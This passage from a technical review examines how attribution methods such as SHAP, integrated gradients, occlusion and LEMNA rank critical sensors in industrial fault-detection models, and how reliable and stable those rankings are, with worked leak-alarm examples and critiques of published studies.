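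Maps of this kind can have thousands of cells, so the amount of computation becomes a problem again. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reduces it in two ways. It groups neighbouring cells into patches, and it replaces the average over all combinations with only two cases per input, so computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. One case removes the input from the actual record, as occlusion does. The other adds it to background records in which everything else is absent. The SHEP score is the average of the two changes in output.

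For the leak alarm with its fixed baseline, removing each of the two sensors lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.4, and adding each one alone raises it by 0.6 and 0.1. SHEP averages these effects to get 0.75 and 0.25, which are also the Shapley values. The two methods always agree when only two sensors affect the score, because each sensor can only come first or last, but they can differ with three. Suppose a score is 1 if three sensors all read low and 0 otherwise. Removing any one sensor lowers the score by 1 and adding any one alone changes nothing, so SHEP assigns 0.5 to each, a total of 1.5. The Shapley values are one third each.

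Chen and colleagues compared SHEP with SHAP on simulated signals, a public bearing dataset and their own gearbox data. On the two real datasets, the cosine similarity between their attributions was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical proportions. However, the SHAP values were estimated from only five random orders. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the attributions, so it would not show whether totals are too large, as in the example with three sensors.

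How much faster SHEP is than SHAP depends on the size of the patches. With 335 patches of the frequency spectrum, SHEP took 11.6 seconds per sample and SHAP took 61.3. With 22 larger patches, SHEP took 0.38 seconds and SHAP took 18.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that SHEP makes explanations feasible during live monitoring. Each sample in this test covered 0.2 seconds of vibration, so even at its fastest setting SHEP could not explain every sample as it arrived, but it could explain those that triggered an alarm.

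## From scores to a ranking of critical sensors

To rank critical sensors, an engineer has to decide what "critical" means and how to combine thousands of attributions into one score per sensor. Either decision can change the ranking, even if the model stays the same.

### Five senses of "critical"

Each of the five senses of "critical" introduced earlier needs its own measurement, and attributing the score to sensors measures only how much each sensor influences the score.

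| Sense | How to measure it | Result for the leak alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the score | SHAP or another attribution of the score | Pressure 0.75, level 0.25, humidity 0 |
| Influence on accuracy | Permutation importance or SAGE | Shuffling pressure costs 32 percentage points, shuffling level or humidity costs none |
| Influence on the decision | Attribution of the output after the threshold | Pressure 1, level 0, humidity 0 |
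| Link to the fault's cause | Engineering knowledge, or tests with known faults | Possibly humidity, if the leak releases steam |
| Harm if the sensor fails | Simulated sensor failures, followed through to their effects on the plant | Pressure, if the alarm is the only protection against leaks |

*Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems* (Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo, 2020) describes permutation importance, which shuffles one sensor's readings among the records and measures how much the model's error grows. The figures in the table use the ten background records from the previous section, eight normal and two from a leak, all of which the alarm classifies correctly. Shuffling the pressures gives some normal records a low pressure and some leak records a normal one, which lowers accuracy to 68% on average. Shuffling the levels changes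 some scores but no decisions, so accuracy stays at 100%. Level therefore receives a quarter of the score but has no importance for accuracy.

In this example, accuracy and the decision depend on the same sensor. In other models, a sensor might correct as many decisions as it makes wrong, so it would influence the decisions without affecting accuracy.

SAGE applies Shapley's formula to the model's performance instead of its score. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared it with mean absolute SHAP values and with Shapley effects, which apply the formula to the model's output over a whole dataset. They trained boosted decision trees on synthetic data with six known relevant inputs. With 100 records of the rarer class per input, each measure picked exactly those six inputs occasionally at most. With 200, SAGE and Shapley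 effects usually did, while SHAP rarely did. Explaining output instead of performance cannot be the only reason for SHAP's weaker result, because Shapley effects also explain output. With both amounts of data, the classifier separated the classes almost perfectly on test data, so good test results do not guarantee a correct ranking.

Researchers can test whether a ranking points to a fault's cause only when they already know the cause. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a known disturbance in the cooling water entering a reactor's heat exchanger. SHAP and integrated gradients both ranked the same three variables highest: the reactor temperature, the temperature of the outgoing cooling water and the setting of the cooling-water valve. All three respond to the disturbance, but none measures the incoming water, where the disturbance began. An engineer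 using the ranking would look in the right part of the plant but would not learn the cause from it.

The fault may also lie in a sensor itself. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) distinguishes finding the faulty sensor from finding the inputs that most affect a model's output. A healthy sensor can have the largest attribution, for instance when it correctly measures a real pressure drop.

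Some studies treat a sensor that is critical in one sense as critical in another without testing this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Sensor Importance-Based Multi-Sensor Integration for Condition Monitoring of Rotating Machinery*, trained a model on data from two vibration sensors on a pump. The model gave an attention weight of 0.64 to the sensor near the drive-end bearing and 0.36 to the other. They attribute the difference to the first sensor's closeness to the fault and suggest using such weights to decide where to place sensors. But the weights only describe how strongly the model scales each signal. Deciding where to place sensors would require comparing the accuracy of models trained on each sensor alone.

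The harm from losing a sensor depends on how it fails and on what else uses its reading. If the leak alarm's pressure transmitter sticks at 15.5 MPa, the score cannot exceed 0.1 and the alarm misses every leak, whereas a failure to zero causes a false alarm. A failed level transmitter never affects this alarm, but it could do serious damage if it also controls a pump, and analysing the diagnostic model alone would not reveal that risk.

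### From a window of attributions to one number per sensor

Suppose a study has attributions φ(*i*, *t*, *n*) for each sensor *i*, time step *t* and case *n*. A common way to obtain one number per sensor is:

importance(*i*) = average over all cases *n* of | sum over *t* of φ(*i*, *t*, *n*) |

The sum over time gives the sensor's net contribution to one output. Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative contributions in different cases from cancelling out.

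The ranking can depend on whether attributions are summed before or after taking absolute values. If a sensor's attributions over four time steps are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, their sum is 0 and the sensor drops out of the ranking. Taking absolute values before summing gives 0.8. The sum of 0 correctly describes the sensor's net effect on the score, while 0.8 measures how strongly its individual readings push the score in either direction. Summing absolute values can also rank a noisy sensor highly, because many small contributions that would otherwise cancel add up.

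Attributions from different models may not have the same units. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) compares seven classifiers that detect shaded solar panels. The SHAP values were in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of shading to that of no shading) for two of them and in probabilities for the other five. The study therefore converted each model's values into shares of that model's total before averaging them. The leading input, a voltage, had an average share of 23%, and the next had 9%. Shares make the models comparable but don't show how large the effects are, since they add up to 100% even for a model whose output hardly changes.

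For a fault classifier, engineers can also group the cases by fault class and rank the sensors separately for each class. They then have to state which output they explain and which cases they include. For example, a ranking based only on correctly diagnosed cases does not show which sensors lead the model to wrong diagnoses.

### Why averages hide rare faults

If a rare fault occurs in 1% of cases, a sensor that contributes 0.8 to the score for that fault and nothing otherwise has an average importance of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. A second sensor that contributes 0.05 in every case has an average importance of 0.05 and ranks higher, although the first may be essential for recognising the rare fault.

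Dropping the low-ranked sensor would then remove the evidence for that fault. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) reports that practitioners usually discard inputs with small average absolute SHAP values. It defines discarding an input as safe only if the input does not affect the model's output anywhere in the range of the data. The sensor with an average of 0.008 fails this condition.

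Ranking sensors separately for each fault class solves the problem, as long as nobody averages the rankings again. Within the rare class, the first sensor has an importance of 0.8 and the second 0.05. The reactor classifier of Shin and colleagues distinguishes 16 conditions. If an engineer averaged 16 such rankings with equal weights, the first sensor would get 0.8 / 16 = 0.05 and only tie with the second. Keeping every sensor that ranks highly for at least one fault is safer. However, the list is longer, and the estimates for rare faults are less certain because 1% of 500 records is only five cases.

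### The duplicate-sensor problem

Plants often measure an important quantity with several transmitters. Suppose the plant with the leak alarm has a second pressure transmitter that always agrees with the first but is not an input to the model. Marginal SHAP combines known readings with background readings, whether or not they occur together. If nearly all background readings are normal, it gives the first transmitter 0.75, the duplicate 0 and level 0.25.

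Conditional SHAP gives a different answer because it uses the known readings to predict the others. This calculation assumes that level is independent of pressure and leaves humidity aside. Knowing either pressure transmitter's reading is then as good as knowing both, and raises the expected score from about 0 to 0.6. Level adds 0.1 when it is added first, which happens in one third of the possible orders, and 0.4 in the rest, where at least one pressure reading is already known. Its value is therefore 0.1/3 + 2 × 0.4/3 = 0.30. The two transmitters share the remaining 0.70, so each gets 0.35.

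| Method | First transmitter | Duplicate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Conditional SHAP with a third agreeing transmitter | 0.225 | 0.225 (each of two) | 0.325 |

When three transmitters measure pressure and agree, level ranks first, although the alarm can't sound unless pressure is low. Pressure ranks lower because of the extra transmitters, but it is as important as before.

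The marginal values suit an audit of the model because they show that the alarm reads only the first transmitter and that a fault in the duplicate cannot affect it. The conditional values are more useful for deciding what to maintain, since they show that the duplicate carries the same evidence of a leak and could replace the first transmitter if it failed. A maintenance team that relied on the marginal ranking might neglect the plant's only backup. But the conditional values do not show that the model would switch to the backup automatically.

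Treating all pressure transmitters as a single input avoids the dilution. Pressure then gets 0.75 and level 0.25, however many pressure transmitters there are. The engineer can decide separately how many the plant needs.

Accuracy measures have a similar problem. Shuffling the first transmitter's readings lowers the alarm's accuracy by 32 percentage points, because the model cannot use the duplicate instead. An engineer who removed the first transmitter and trained a new model would probably lose no accuracy, because the new model could learn from the duplicate. Rengasamy and colleagues describe removal with retraining as a version of permutation importance that is more accurate but takes more computation. With duplicate sensors, however, permutation importance measures how much the present model relies on a sensor, while removal with retraining measures whether any model would need it.

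### LiteInception: keeping the sensors on which four methods agree

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiteInception*, ranked sensors for a model that distinguishes 19 maintenance problems in Cessna 172 aircraft. Using recordings from real flights, they first reduced 23 sensors to 15. They based the selection on three measures: the statistical link between a sensor and the fault labels, the gradient of the model's training error, and weights that the network learns for each sensor. They also removed sensors that were redundant or had no plausible causal link to the faults. Fuel quantity, for example, was statistically informative, but they suspected this was only because certain faults coincide with longer flights.

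The accuracy of a larger comparison model rose from 69.7% to 77.6% when it used only the 15 remaining sensors. This supports the selection as a whole but not every reason behind it. Wei and colleagues excluded airspeed and altitude partly because they considered them consequences of faults rather than causes. But many of the sensors they kept, such as those for cylinder temperature, also measure consequences of faults, and diagnosis depends on such consequences.

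The ranking for each fault class then took four steps:

1. Select 30 correctly classified flights at random.
2. Calculate attributions with plain gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal maps by their gradients.
3. Average each method's attributions over the flights and sum them over time.
4. List each method's top five sensors and keep those that appear on all four lists.

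The rarest class makes up less than 1% of the data, or about ten of the 1,026 test flights, so it cannot have supplied 30 different flights.

Seventeen classes had at least one sensor on all four lists, and two had none. For an oil cooler in need of maintenance, the four lists shared two cylinder-head temperatures and the main battery current. Across all 19 classes, a sensor appeared on all four lists 29 times. If each method had picked five of the 15 sensors at random, the expected number would be 19 × 15 × (1/3)⁴, or about 3.5. The agreement is well above chance, but the methods are not independent, because all four explain the same network and three use its gradients.

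Requiring agreement also removes sensors that a single method ranks very highly. Wei and colleagues report the sensors that integrated gradients ranks highest for 12 classes, and in nine of these classes the top sensor is missing from the agreed list. Six of the nine missing sensors are exhaust gas temperatures, which never appear on an agreed list even though they respond directly to combustion problems. Absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a sensor is unimportant.

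Grad-CAM's role is also unclear, because the paper's formula for it gives one value per time step and none per sensor. Ranking sensors from its output requires a further step. Wei and colleagues also say the attributions independently confirm the original choice of 15 sensors, since the two largely overlap. That overlap is unavoidable, because the final model receives only those 15 sensors.

Majority voting is a less strict way to combine methods. Rengasamy and colleagues tested a version of it on 45 synthetic datasets with known importances. Their version finds each input's most common rank and averages the values from the methods that assigned that rank. When all inputs mattered, the average error was 0.127 for voting and 0.173 for SHAP alone. When only 20% mattered, voting did worse, with an error of 0.031 against 0.022. A plant with dozens of sensors and a local fault may be closer to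 the second case. The method also assumes that inputs are only weakly correlated, which is rarely true of plant sensors.

### Combining SHAP with ablation in a reactor model

*Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) combines two methods to rank sensors with less computation. Its model locates a broken coolant pipe in a reactor and estimates the size of the break. An encoder compresses 7,600 readings (38 plant parameters with 200 samples each) into 128 numbers, and boosted trees make the diagnosis from these numbers. SHAP values for all 7,600 readings would have taken too much computation, so Li and colleagues calculated them only for the 128 numbers.

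For each of the 128 numbers, they added the absolute SHAP values for break location and break size, then scaled the sums into weights that total one. Next, they replaced ten-second stretches of each plant parameter with a constant value of 0.5 (ablation) and recorded how much each number changed. They multiplied each change by that number's weight and added the products for each parameter. If replacing a stretch changes one number by 0.5 and another by 0.1, and their weights are 0.2 and 0.6, that stretch contributes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16.

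For eight simulated accidents with breaks 9.1 to 9.7 cm wide, the water level in the reactor's pressure vessel ranked first. The water levels in the steam generator and the pressuriser followed, then the highest average temperature among the coolant loops and the average temperature of loop 2.

These results depend on some questionable steps. The weights combine attributions for a class output with attributions for a size output, so the output with the larger numerical scale can dominate the weights. Multiplying changes by fixed weights assumes that each of the 128 numbers has the same importance in every accident. The fourth and fifth parameters may be near-duplicates, because the highest loop average always equals the average of one of the loops.

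To check the top five parameters, Li and colleagues plotted them and observed that their curves differed between accidents. Lower-ranked parameters might differ just as much, and a difference between curves does not show that the model uses the parameter. A direct test would have been to ablate the top five, measure the loss of accuracy, and do the same with five others.

### Comparing SHAP rankings with prognostic metrics

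Engineers who estimate remaining useful life often assess sensors before they train a model. Three metrics describe how well a sensor's readings track wear:

- Monotonicity is the number of upward steps minus the number of downward steps, as an absolute value, divided by the total number of steps.
- Trendability is the absolute correlation between the reading and time, averaged over the engines.
- Prognosability is exp(−*s*/*d*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the readings at failure and *d* is the average absolute change from the first reading to the last.

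A sensor that reads 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4 has three upward steps and one downward step, so its monotonicity is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If a sensor's readings change by 10 on average over an engine's life and their standard deviation at failure is 5, its prognosability is exp(−5/10), or about 0.61. If every engine fails at the same reading, prognosability is 1.

Researchers compared these metrics with SHAP on a subset of the C-MAPSS jet-engine data covering 260 engines and six operating conditions. They averaged the three metrics for each sensor, trained two tree-based models on 208 engines, and ranked the sensors by mean absolute SHAP value on the other 52. The rank correlation between the metrics and SHAP was 0.68 for one model and 0.64 for the other, where 1 means an identical order.

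The main difference between the rankings was the bypass ratio, the ratio of air flowing around the engine core to air flowing through it. It ranked first in the SHAP results but had low prognosability. Both rankings could still be right, because the metrics are calculated for each sensor alone, while a model can combine a clear trend in one sensor with information from others. The bypass ratio is also strongly correlated with the pressure at the compressor outlet, so a model trained without it would probably rely more on that pressure.

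Even where the rankings agree, the model may use a sensor in a physically implausible way. Both rankings placed turbine outlet temperature high. It normally rises as the simulated engines wear out, yet high readings raised the model's estimate of remaining life. Differences between the six operating conditions may explain this. Ranking by absolute values hides this problem, so engineers also need to check the signs of the attributions.

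## How accurate and stable the rankings are

Researchers test sensor rankings for three properties. A ranking is faithful if it correctly describes which inputs the model uses. It is stable if it hardly changes when the readings contain a little noise or when engineers retrain the model. It agrees with the true fault if the faulty component comes at or near the top. A ranking can have one of these properties and lack the others.

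The leak alarm shows how a faithful ranking can put a working sensor above the faulty one. Suppose the level transmitter fails and reads 90% when the true level is 60%. The control system drains the vessel in response, the pressure falls to 12 MPa, and the alarm sounds with a score of 0.6. Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all assign the whole 0.6 to pressure and nothing to level, because a level reading of 90% adds nothing to the score. These attributions describe the model correctly, but the pressure transmitter works properly, so replacing it would not fix the fault.

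### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked inputs with baseline values and measuring how much the output changes. In the usual leak case, where both readings are low, the first deletion is the same as occlusion. Removing pressure lowers the score by 0.9, while removing level lowers it by only 0.4. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the highest-ranked inputs. Pressure alone raises the score to 0.6 and level alone raises it to 0.1, so both tests support ranking pressure first.

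These tests check only the order of the inputs. Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.25 get the same result as integrated gradients of 0.6 and 0.4, although the two methods assign different importance to the level.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both tests on their jet-engine networks, using 40 test engines from the simplest part of the data. They ranked every cell of the 30-cycle input window by its absolute attribution, then set the top 20% to zero and recorded how far the predicted remaining life moved. For the insertion test, they kept only the top 20% and recorded how far the prediction was from the original.

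| | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LSTM | LSTM | Transformer |
| Change after deleting the top 20% | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles | 12.6 cycles |
| Gap left after inserting only the top 20% | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 39.1 cycles |
| Rank correlation under noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation between two training runs | 0.63 | 0.56 | not tested |

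The result is evidence against attention, but the comparison is not quite fair. The attention weights came from a different network, whose output may change less when cells are deleted, however they are ranked. The attention map also repeats one time profile for all sensors, so deleting its top 20% removes about six whole cycles and leaves the other 24 untouched, whereas integrated gradients and occlusion can pick out single sensors at single moments. Nguyen and colleagues do not report what happens when random cells are deleted, so it is unclear how much of the 36-cycle change is due to good ranking.

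Zero is the training average in these data, so setting cells to zero in a deletion test on a worn engine makes some readings in the window jump to average values and back again, which no real engine does. The prediction may then change because the network has lost information or because it reacts unpredictably to an unrealistic input. The test also favours integrated gradients and occlusion, since both use the same zeros in their calculations.

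On the two parts of the data with six operating conditions, deletion changed the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles for occlusion and 42 and 35 cycles for integrated gradients. Zeros are probably even less realistic there, because they represent the average of six operating conditions, which may not match any of them.

Retraining the model on only the selected inputs tests a ranking without giving the model records unlike its training data. Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026) did this in *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* for a network that locates faults in recordings from automotive test drives. They ranked 24 inputs with four attribution methods and kept the top ten. Accuracy fell from 97.40% to 95.62%, and training time fell from 22,999 seconds to 5,413.

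The ten inputs evidently contain most of the information the task needs. But the study includes no network trained on ten randomly chosen inputs, which might do nearly as well if many of the 24 inputs carry overlapping information. The ranking also varied with the baseline. The air-fuel ratio at the catalytic converter stood out when the baseline was random, but it was not among the final ten.

Even a fair deletion test may not show whether an attribution points to the right part of the data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* using synthetic signals of 150 time steps. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a level shift, at a random position in noise, and the two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. They trained two types of network on eight such datasets and explained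 the networks' predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

Each explanation received two scores. One measured how well the high attributions coincided with the hidden pattern. The other compared the network's confidence after deleting the least relevant steps first with its confidence after deleting the most relevant first. The two scores were only weakly correlated, and which class had the better explanations often depended on the score used.

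Redundancy could be one reason. If a level shift lasts 60 steps, the network may still recognise it after 20 of them are deleted, so a correct attribution gets a poor deletion score. The experiment tested positions in a single signal, but duplicate sensors could have the same effect on a sensor ranking.

### Stability under noise and retraining

To test stability, Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the rescaled readings, with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5% of each sensor's normal variation. They recalculated the attributions and compared the new order of the cells with the original. The rank correlation was 0.98 for all three methods, even though attention did much worse than the others in the deletion test. A map that ignored the readings would have a correlation of 1, so noise stability is weak evidence of faithfulness.

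A high average can also hide unstable cases near a threshold. In the leak alarm with a pressure of 12 MPa, a level reading of 39.9% gives Shapley values of 0.75 for pressure and 0.25 for level. At 40.1%, pressure gets 0.6 and level gets 0. Noise of 0.2 percentage points can therefore remove level from the explanation, but only when the reading is close to 40%. The noise level in the jet-engine test followed a convention, so engineers who repeat the test should use the known measurement error of their own sensors.

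Retraining changed the rankings much more. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the LSTM on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. The rank correlation between the two networks' attributions was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

When several sensors respond to the same wear, one network can rely mostly on exhaust temperature and another on pressure, with nearly equal accuracy. Their sensor rankings will then differ, though each may be faithful to its own network. A ranking from a single network therefore partly reflects chance in its training. An engineer who wants to know which sensors matter for the task should train several networks and look for sensors that rank highly in most of them. To audit the network in service, the engineer should use that network's own ranking and recalculate it after every retraining.

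The figures of 0.63 and 0.56 come from a single pair of networks and compare individual cells. Adding up each sensor's attributions over time might give better agreement, because two networks could use the same sensor at slightly different moments. The study does not test this.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Changing the attribution method can also change the ranking for the same model and case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked at the top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Almost all of them thought the numerical values from different methods could not be compared.

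Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. One of their measures was feature agreement:

feature agreement = number of inputs that appear in both top-*k* lists / *k*

This measure can be high simply because a dataset has few inputs. One of the datasets, on defendants' risk of reoffending, has only seven, so any two top-five lists share at least three inputs. The agreement therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. Correlations over the full ranking are more informative here. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in several cases, meaning their orders were closer to reversed than to identical.

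Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is because gradients measure a reading's effect per unit, while integrated gradients measure how much the reading contributed to a particular score. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 per degree of temperature and by 0.5 per bar of pressure, and the readings are 20 degrees and 1 bar above the baseline. The gradient ranks pressure first, with 0.5 against 0.1, but integrated gradients rank temperature first, with 2.0 against 0.5.

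*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise argues that methods disagree mostly because they measure effects differently, and much less because some are better than others. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a badly posed question. In their view, choosing an explanation means choosing which mathematical properties it should have. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

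This argument applies only when the methods work as intended. The integrated gradients of 0.84 and 2.0 calculated earlier were wrong because they used too few points, and KernelSHAP can give different results between runs when it uses too few samples. An engineer should therefore first repeat each calculation on the same model, then check that both methods explain the same output from the same baseline. Any remaining difference can be useful, as in the leak alarm, where it shows that part of the score depends on both readings being low.

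In practice, few people seem to resolve disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Keeping only the sensors on which several methods agree, as the LiteInception study did for aircraft, avoids having to choose between methods. But methods that explain the same model can agree even when the model reacts to the wrong sensor.

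### Finding the manipulated component in industrial plants

The largest of these tests against known faults is the 2024 study by Fung and colleagues. They collected 156 manipulations, each of a single known sensor or actuator (a component, such as a valve or pump, that carries out commands). Of these, 43 came from attacks on a real water treatment plant, 24 from attacks on a water distribution system, and 89 from a simulated chemical process. Five anomaly detectors monitored the data: two statistical models and three neural networks, namely a convolutional network (CNN), a GRU and an LSTM.

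The simplest ranking sorts components by raw error, the gap between the detector's prediction and the actual reading. Earlier studies reported good results with it. In one, the few largest errors led to the right component in eight of ten attacks on the water treatment plant, but the study covered only those ten of the dataset's 32 attacks.

On the broader set, ranking by raw error put the manipulated component first in 24% to 39% of the cases that the neural networks detected. For the statistical models, the figures were 8% and 18%. Fung and colleagues suggest that these models do worse because they treat each component separately, so every component that reacts to the manipulation also looks abnormal.

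Dividing the manipulated component's position in the ranking by the number of components makes it possible to compare plants of different sizes. A random order would give an average of about 0.5. An average of 0.19 in a plant with 51 components means roughly tenth place.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first by raw error | In the top ten by raw error | Average relative position: raw error | SHAP | Saliency | LEMNA |
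|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Fung and colleagues tested SHAP, LEMNA and a saliency method that multiplies each reading by its gradient. LEMNA was developed for security software and, much like LIME, fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one case. When applied at the moment of detection, all three methods ranked the manipulated component lower on average than raw error did.

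The three methods had done much better in a preliminary test. Fung and colleagues took a window of normal data and treated the detector's own prediction as the true next reading, so that the error was zero. They then changed a single input by two standard deviations. Because that input was the only source of error, a faithful attribution had to rank it first. Saliency and LEMNA beat raw error for every network and plant, and SHAP did so everywhere except in the chemical process.

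The contrast between the two tests is the best evidence that faithfulness and fault-finding are separate properties. Both tests used the same detectors and attribution methods, but the preliminary test changed only one input. In a real plant, the control system and the physical process respond to the manipulation, and many readings change within seconds or minutes.

### The effects of timing and component type

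In one attack on the water treatment plant, for example, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which caused a reverse-osmosis unit to shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to trigger the alarm. The GRU detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, once the rest of the plant had drifted far enough from its expected state. By then the large errors were in components reacting to the shutdown.

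Rankings can also be poor when an attack is detected early, because each network looks at the last 50 time steps and most of that window still contains normal data soon after the attack starts. For the CNN, LEMNA's average relative position was 0.39 for attacks detected within 50 steps of their start, 0.12 for those detected between 50 and 99 steps, and 0.10 for those detected later. About half of all detections came within those first 50 steps, so LEMNA's rankings were often poor when operators had the most time to act.

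The evidence that late detection harms rankings is more mixed. For all three networks, SHAP and saliency did worse when detection came after 100 steps than when it came between 50 and 99, which is consistent with side effects gradually hiding the cause. Ranking by raw error did better for two of the three. Only 9 to 12 attacks fell into the 50–99 group, and the groups contain different attacks, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

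Fung and colleagues therefore also tested a fixed window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA improved from 0.25 to 0.11 for the CNN, from 0.24 to 0.08 for the GRU and from 0.24 to 0.11 for the LSTM, making it the best method for all three. It did about as well on attacks the detectors had missed. Raw error did much worse on those attacks because they produced only small errors.

Operators do not know during an attack when it started, so they cannot use this window in real time. They could use it afterwards, when they can search stored plant data for the likely start. So attribution may be more useful for investigating an incident than for responding to an alarm.

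With the window fixed in this way, the type of component also made a large difference:

| Manipulated component | Raw error | SHAP, saliency and LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.15–0.16 | 0.08–0.20 |
| Actuator with continuous values | 0.31–0.39 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Actuator with fixed states, such as on and off | 0.33–0.36 | 0.25–0.33 |

The ranges cover the three neural networks. The attribution methods were excellent for continuous actuators, where raw error did badly. They did poorly with on/off components, probably because they treat the two states as points on a continuous scale, although a valve may have no half-on state.

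Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones for every method. Simultaneous manipulations were also harder to locate. LEMNA's average position was about 0.07 when an attacker changed one component and 0.25 when an attacker changed several.

Gradual changes may be the hardest. In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues changed a sensor reading slowly, instead of all at once, to the same final value. The LSTM took an average of 1,090 seconds to detect the slow change, compared with 174 for the sudden one, and the position LEMNA gave the sensor worsened from 0.07 to 0.63, which is worse than a random order. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but many real faults, such as sensor drift and wear, develop slowly.

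### Combining raw error with attributions

Raw error works well for sensors and attribution methods work well for continuous actuators, so Fung and colleagues combined them. After putting the three values on a common scale, they calculated:

combined score = raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

β is 1 for sensors and larger for actuators, where values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best, depending on the plant and the timing. With β at 2.5, the combination ranked better than any single method at most time steps, both for the window that begins with the attack and for the one available at detection. The best results came 25 to 50 seconds after detection. The same attacks were used to choose β and to measure the improvement, so the gain on a new plant may be smaller. But even a plain average with β at 1 beat the individual methods, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the choice of β.

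How accurate these rankings need to be depends on how operators use them. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists of suspected components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten averaged 4.29 if it missed the true cause 5% of the time, 2.86 if it missed 20% of the time and 1.57 if it missed 40% of the time. In the main test, the ten components with the largest raw errors did not include the manipulated one in 28% to 34% of the detected cases. The sample is small, but the ratings suggest that a list of ten would have to be considerably more accurate for operators to find it very useful.

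### Other tests with a known cause

Tests on simulated spacecraft faults gave similarly mixed results. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn the craft by spinning. In every faulty flight, one actuator temporarily lost some or all of its strength. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 15 flights to detect the fault, then used LIME and SHAP to explain its correct detections in 1,000 faulty test flights per scenario. The correct explanation was the commanded or actual output along the affected axis, which corresponded to two or three inputs.

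| Scenario | LIME: right input first | SHAP: right input first | LIME: right input in top three | SHAP: right input in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the spacecraft | 45% | 41% | not stated | not stated |
| Rendezvous, same start each time | 36% | 49% | 73% | 82% |
| Rendezvous, random start | 27% | 32% | 60% | 64% |

Narayan and Martin conclude that both methods produce high-quality explanations. However, their study does not compare the top-three figures with chance, which is needed to interpret them. The rendezvous models had between 0 and 19 irrelevant inputs. If 3 of 12 inputs are correct answers, a random order puts at least one of them in the top three 62% of the time. Without the results for each number of inputs, readers cannot tell whether the methods did better than chance in the random-start scenario.

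The quality of the explanations also depended on the classifier. Narayan and Martin measured the classifier by its F1 score, which is 1 when there are no false alarms and no missed faults. In the easiest rendezvous flights with a fixed start, the F1 score was 0.83, and the cosine similarity between the SHAP values and the right answer was 0.81. In the hardest flights with a random start, these figures were 0.23 and 0.50. SHAP may not be at fault, because a poor classifier may react to the wrong inputs, and a faithful explanation would then point to those inputs. The study included no deletion test, so its results can't show whether the errors came from SHAP or the classifier.

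Identifying the exact faulty component was harder than identifying the affected axis. When only that component counted as correct, the average similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.54 for SHAP and from 0.67 to 0.48 for LIME.

Attribution did much better in an experiment without downstream effects. Muaz, Sajid and colleagues made 1,540 plastic parts using 77 combinations of six machine settings and trained two models to predict each part's weight (*Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, 2025). They chose the combinations so that no two settings were correlated. In some runs, they changed only one setting from its middle value, so that setting was the known cause of any change in weight. SHAP ranked that setting first in every case except cooling time in the random forest model.

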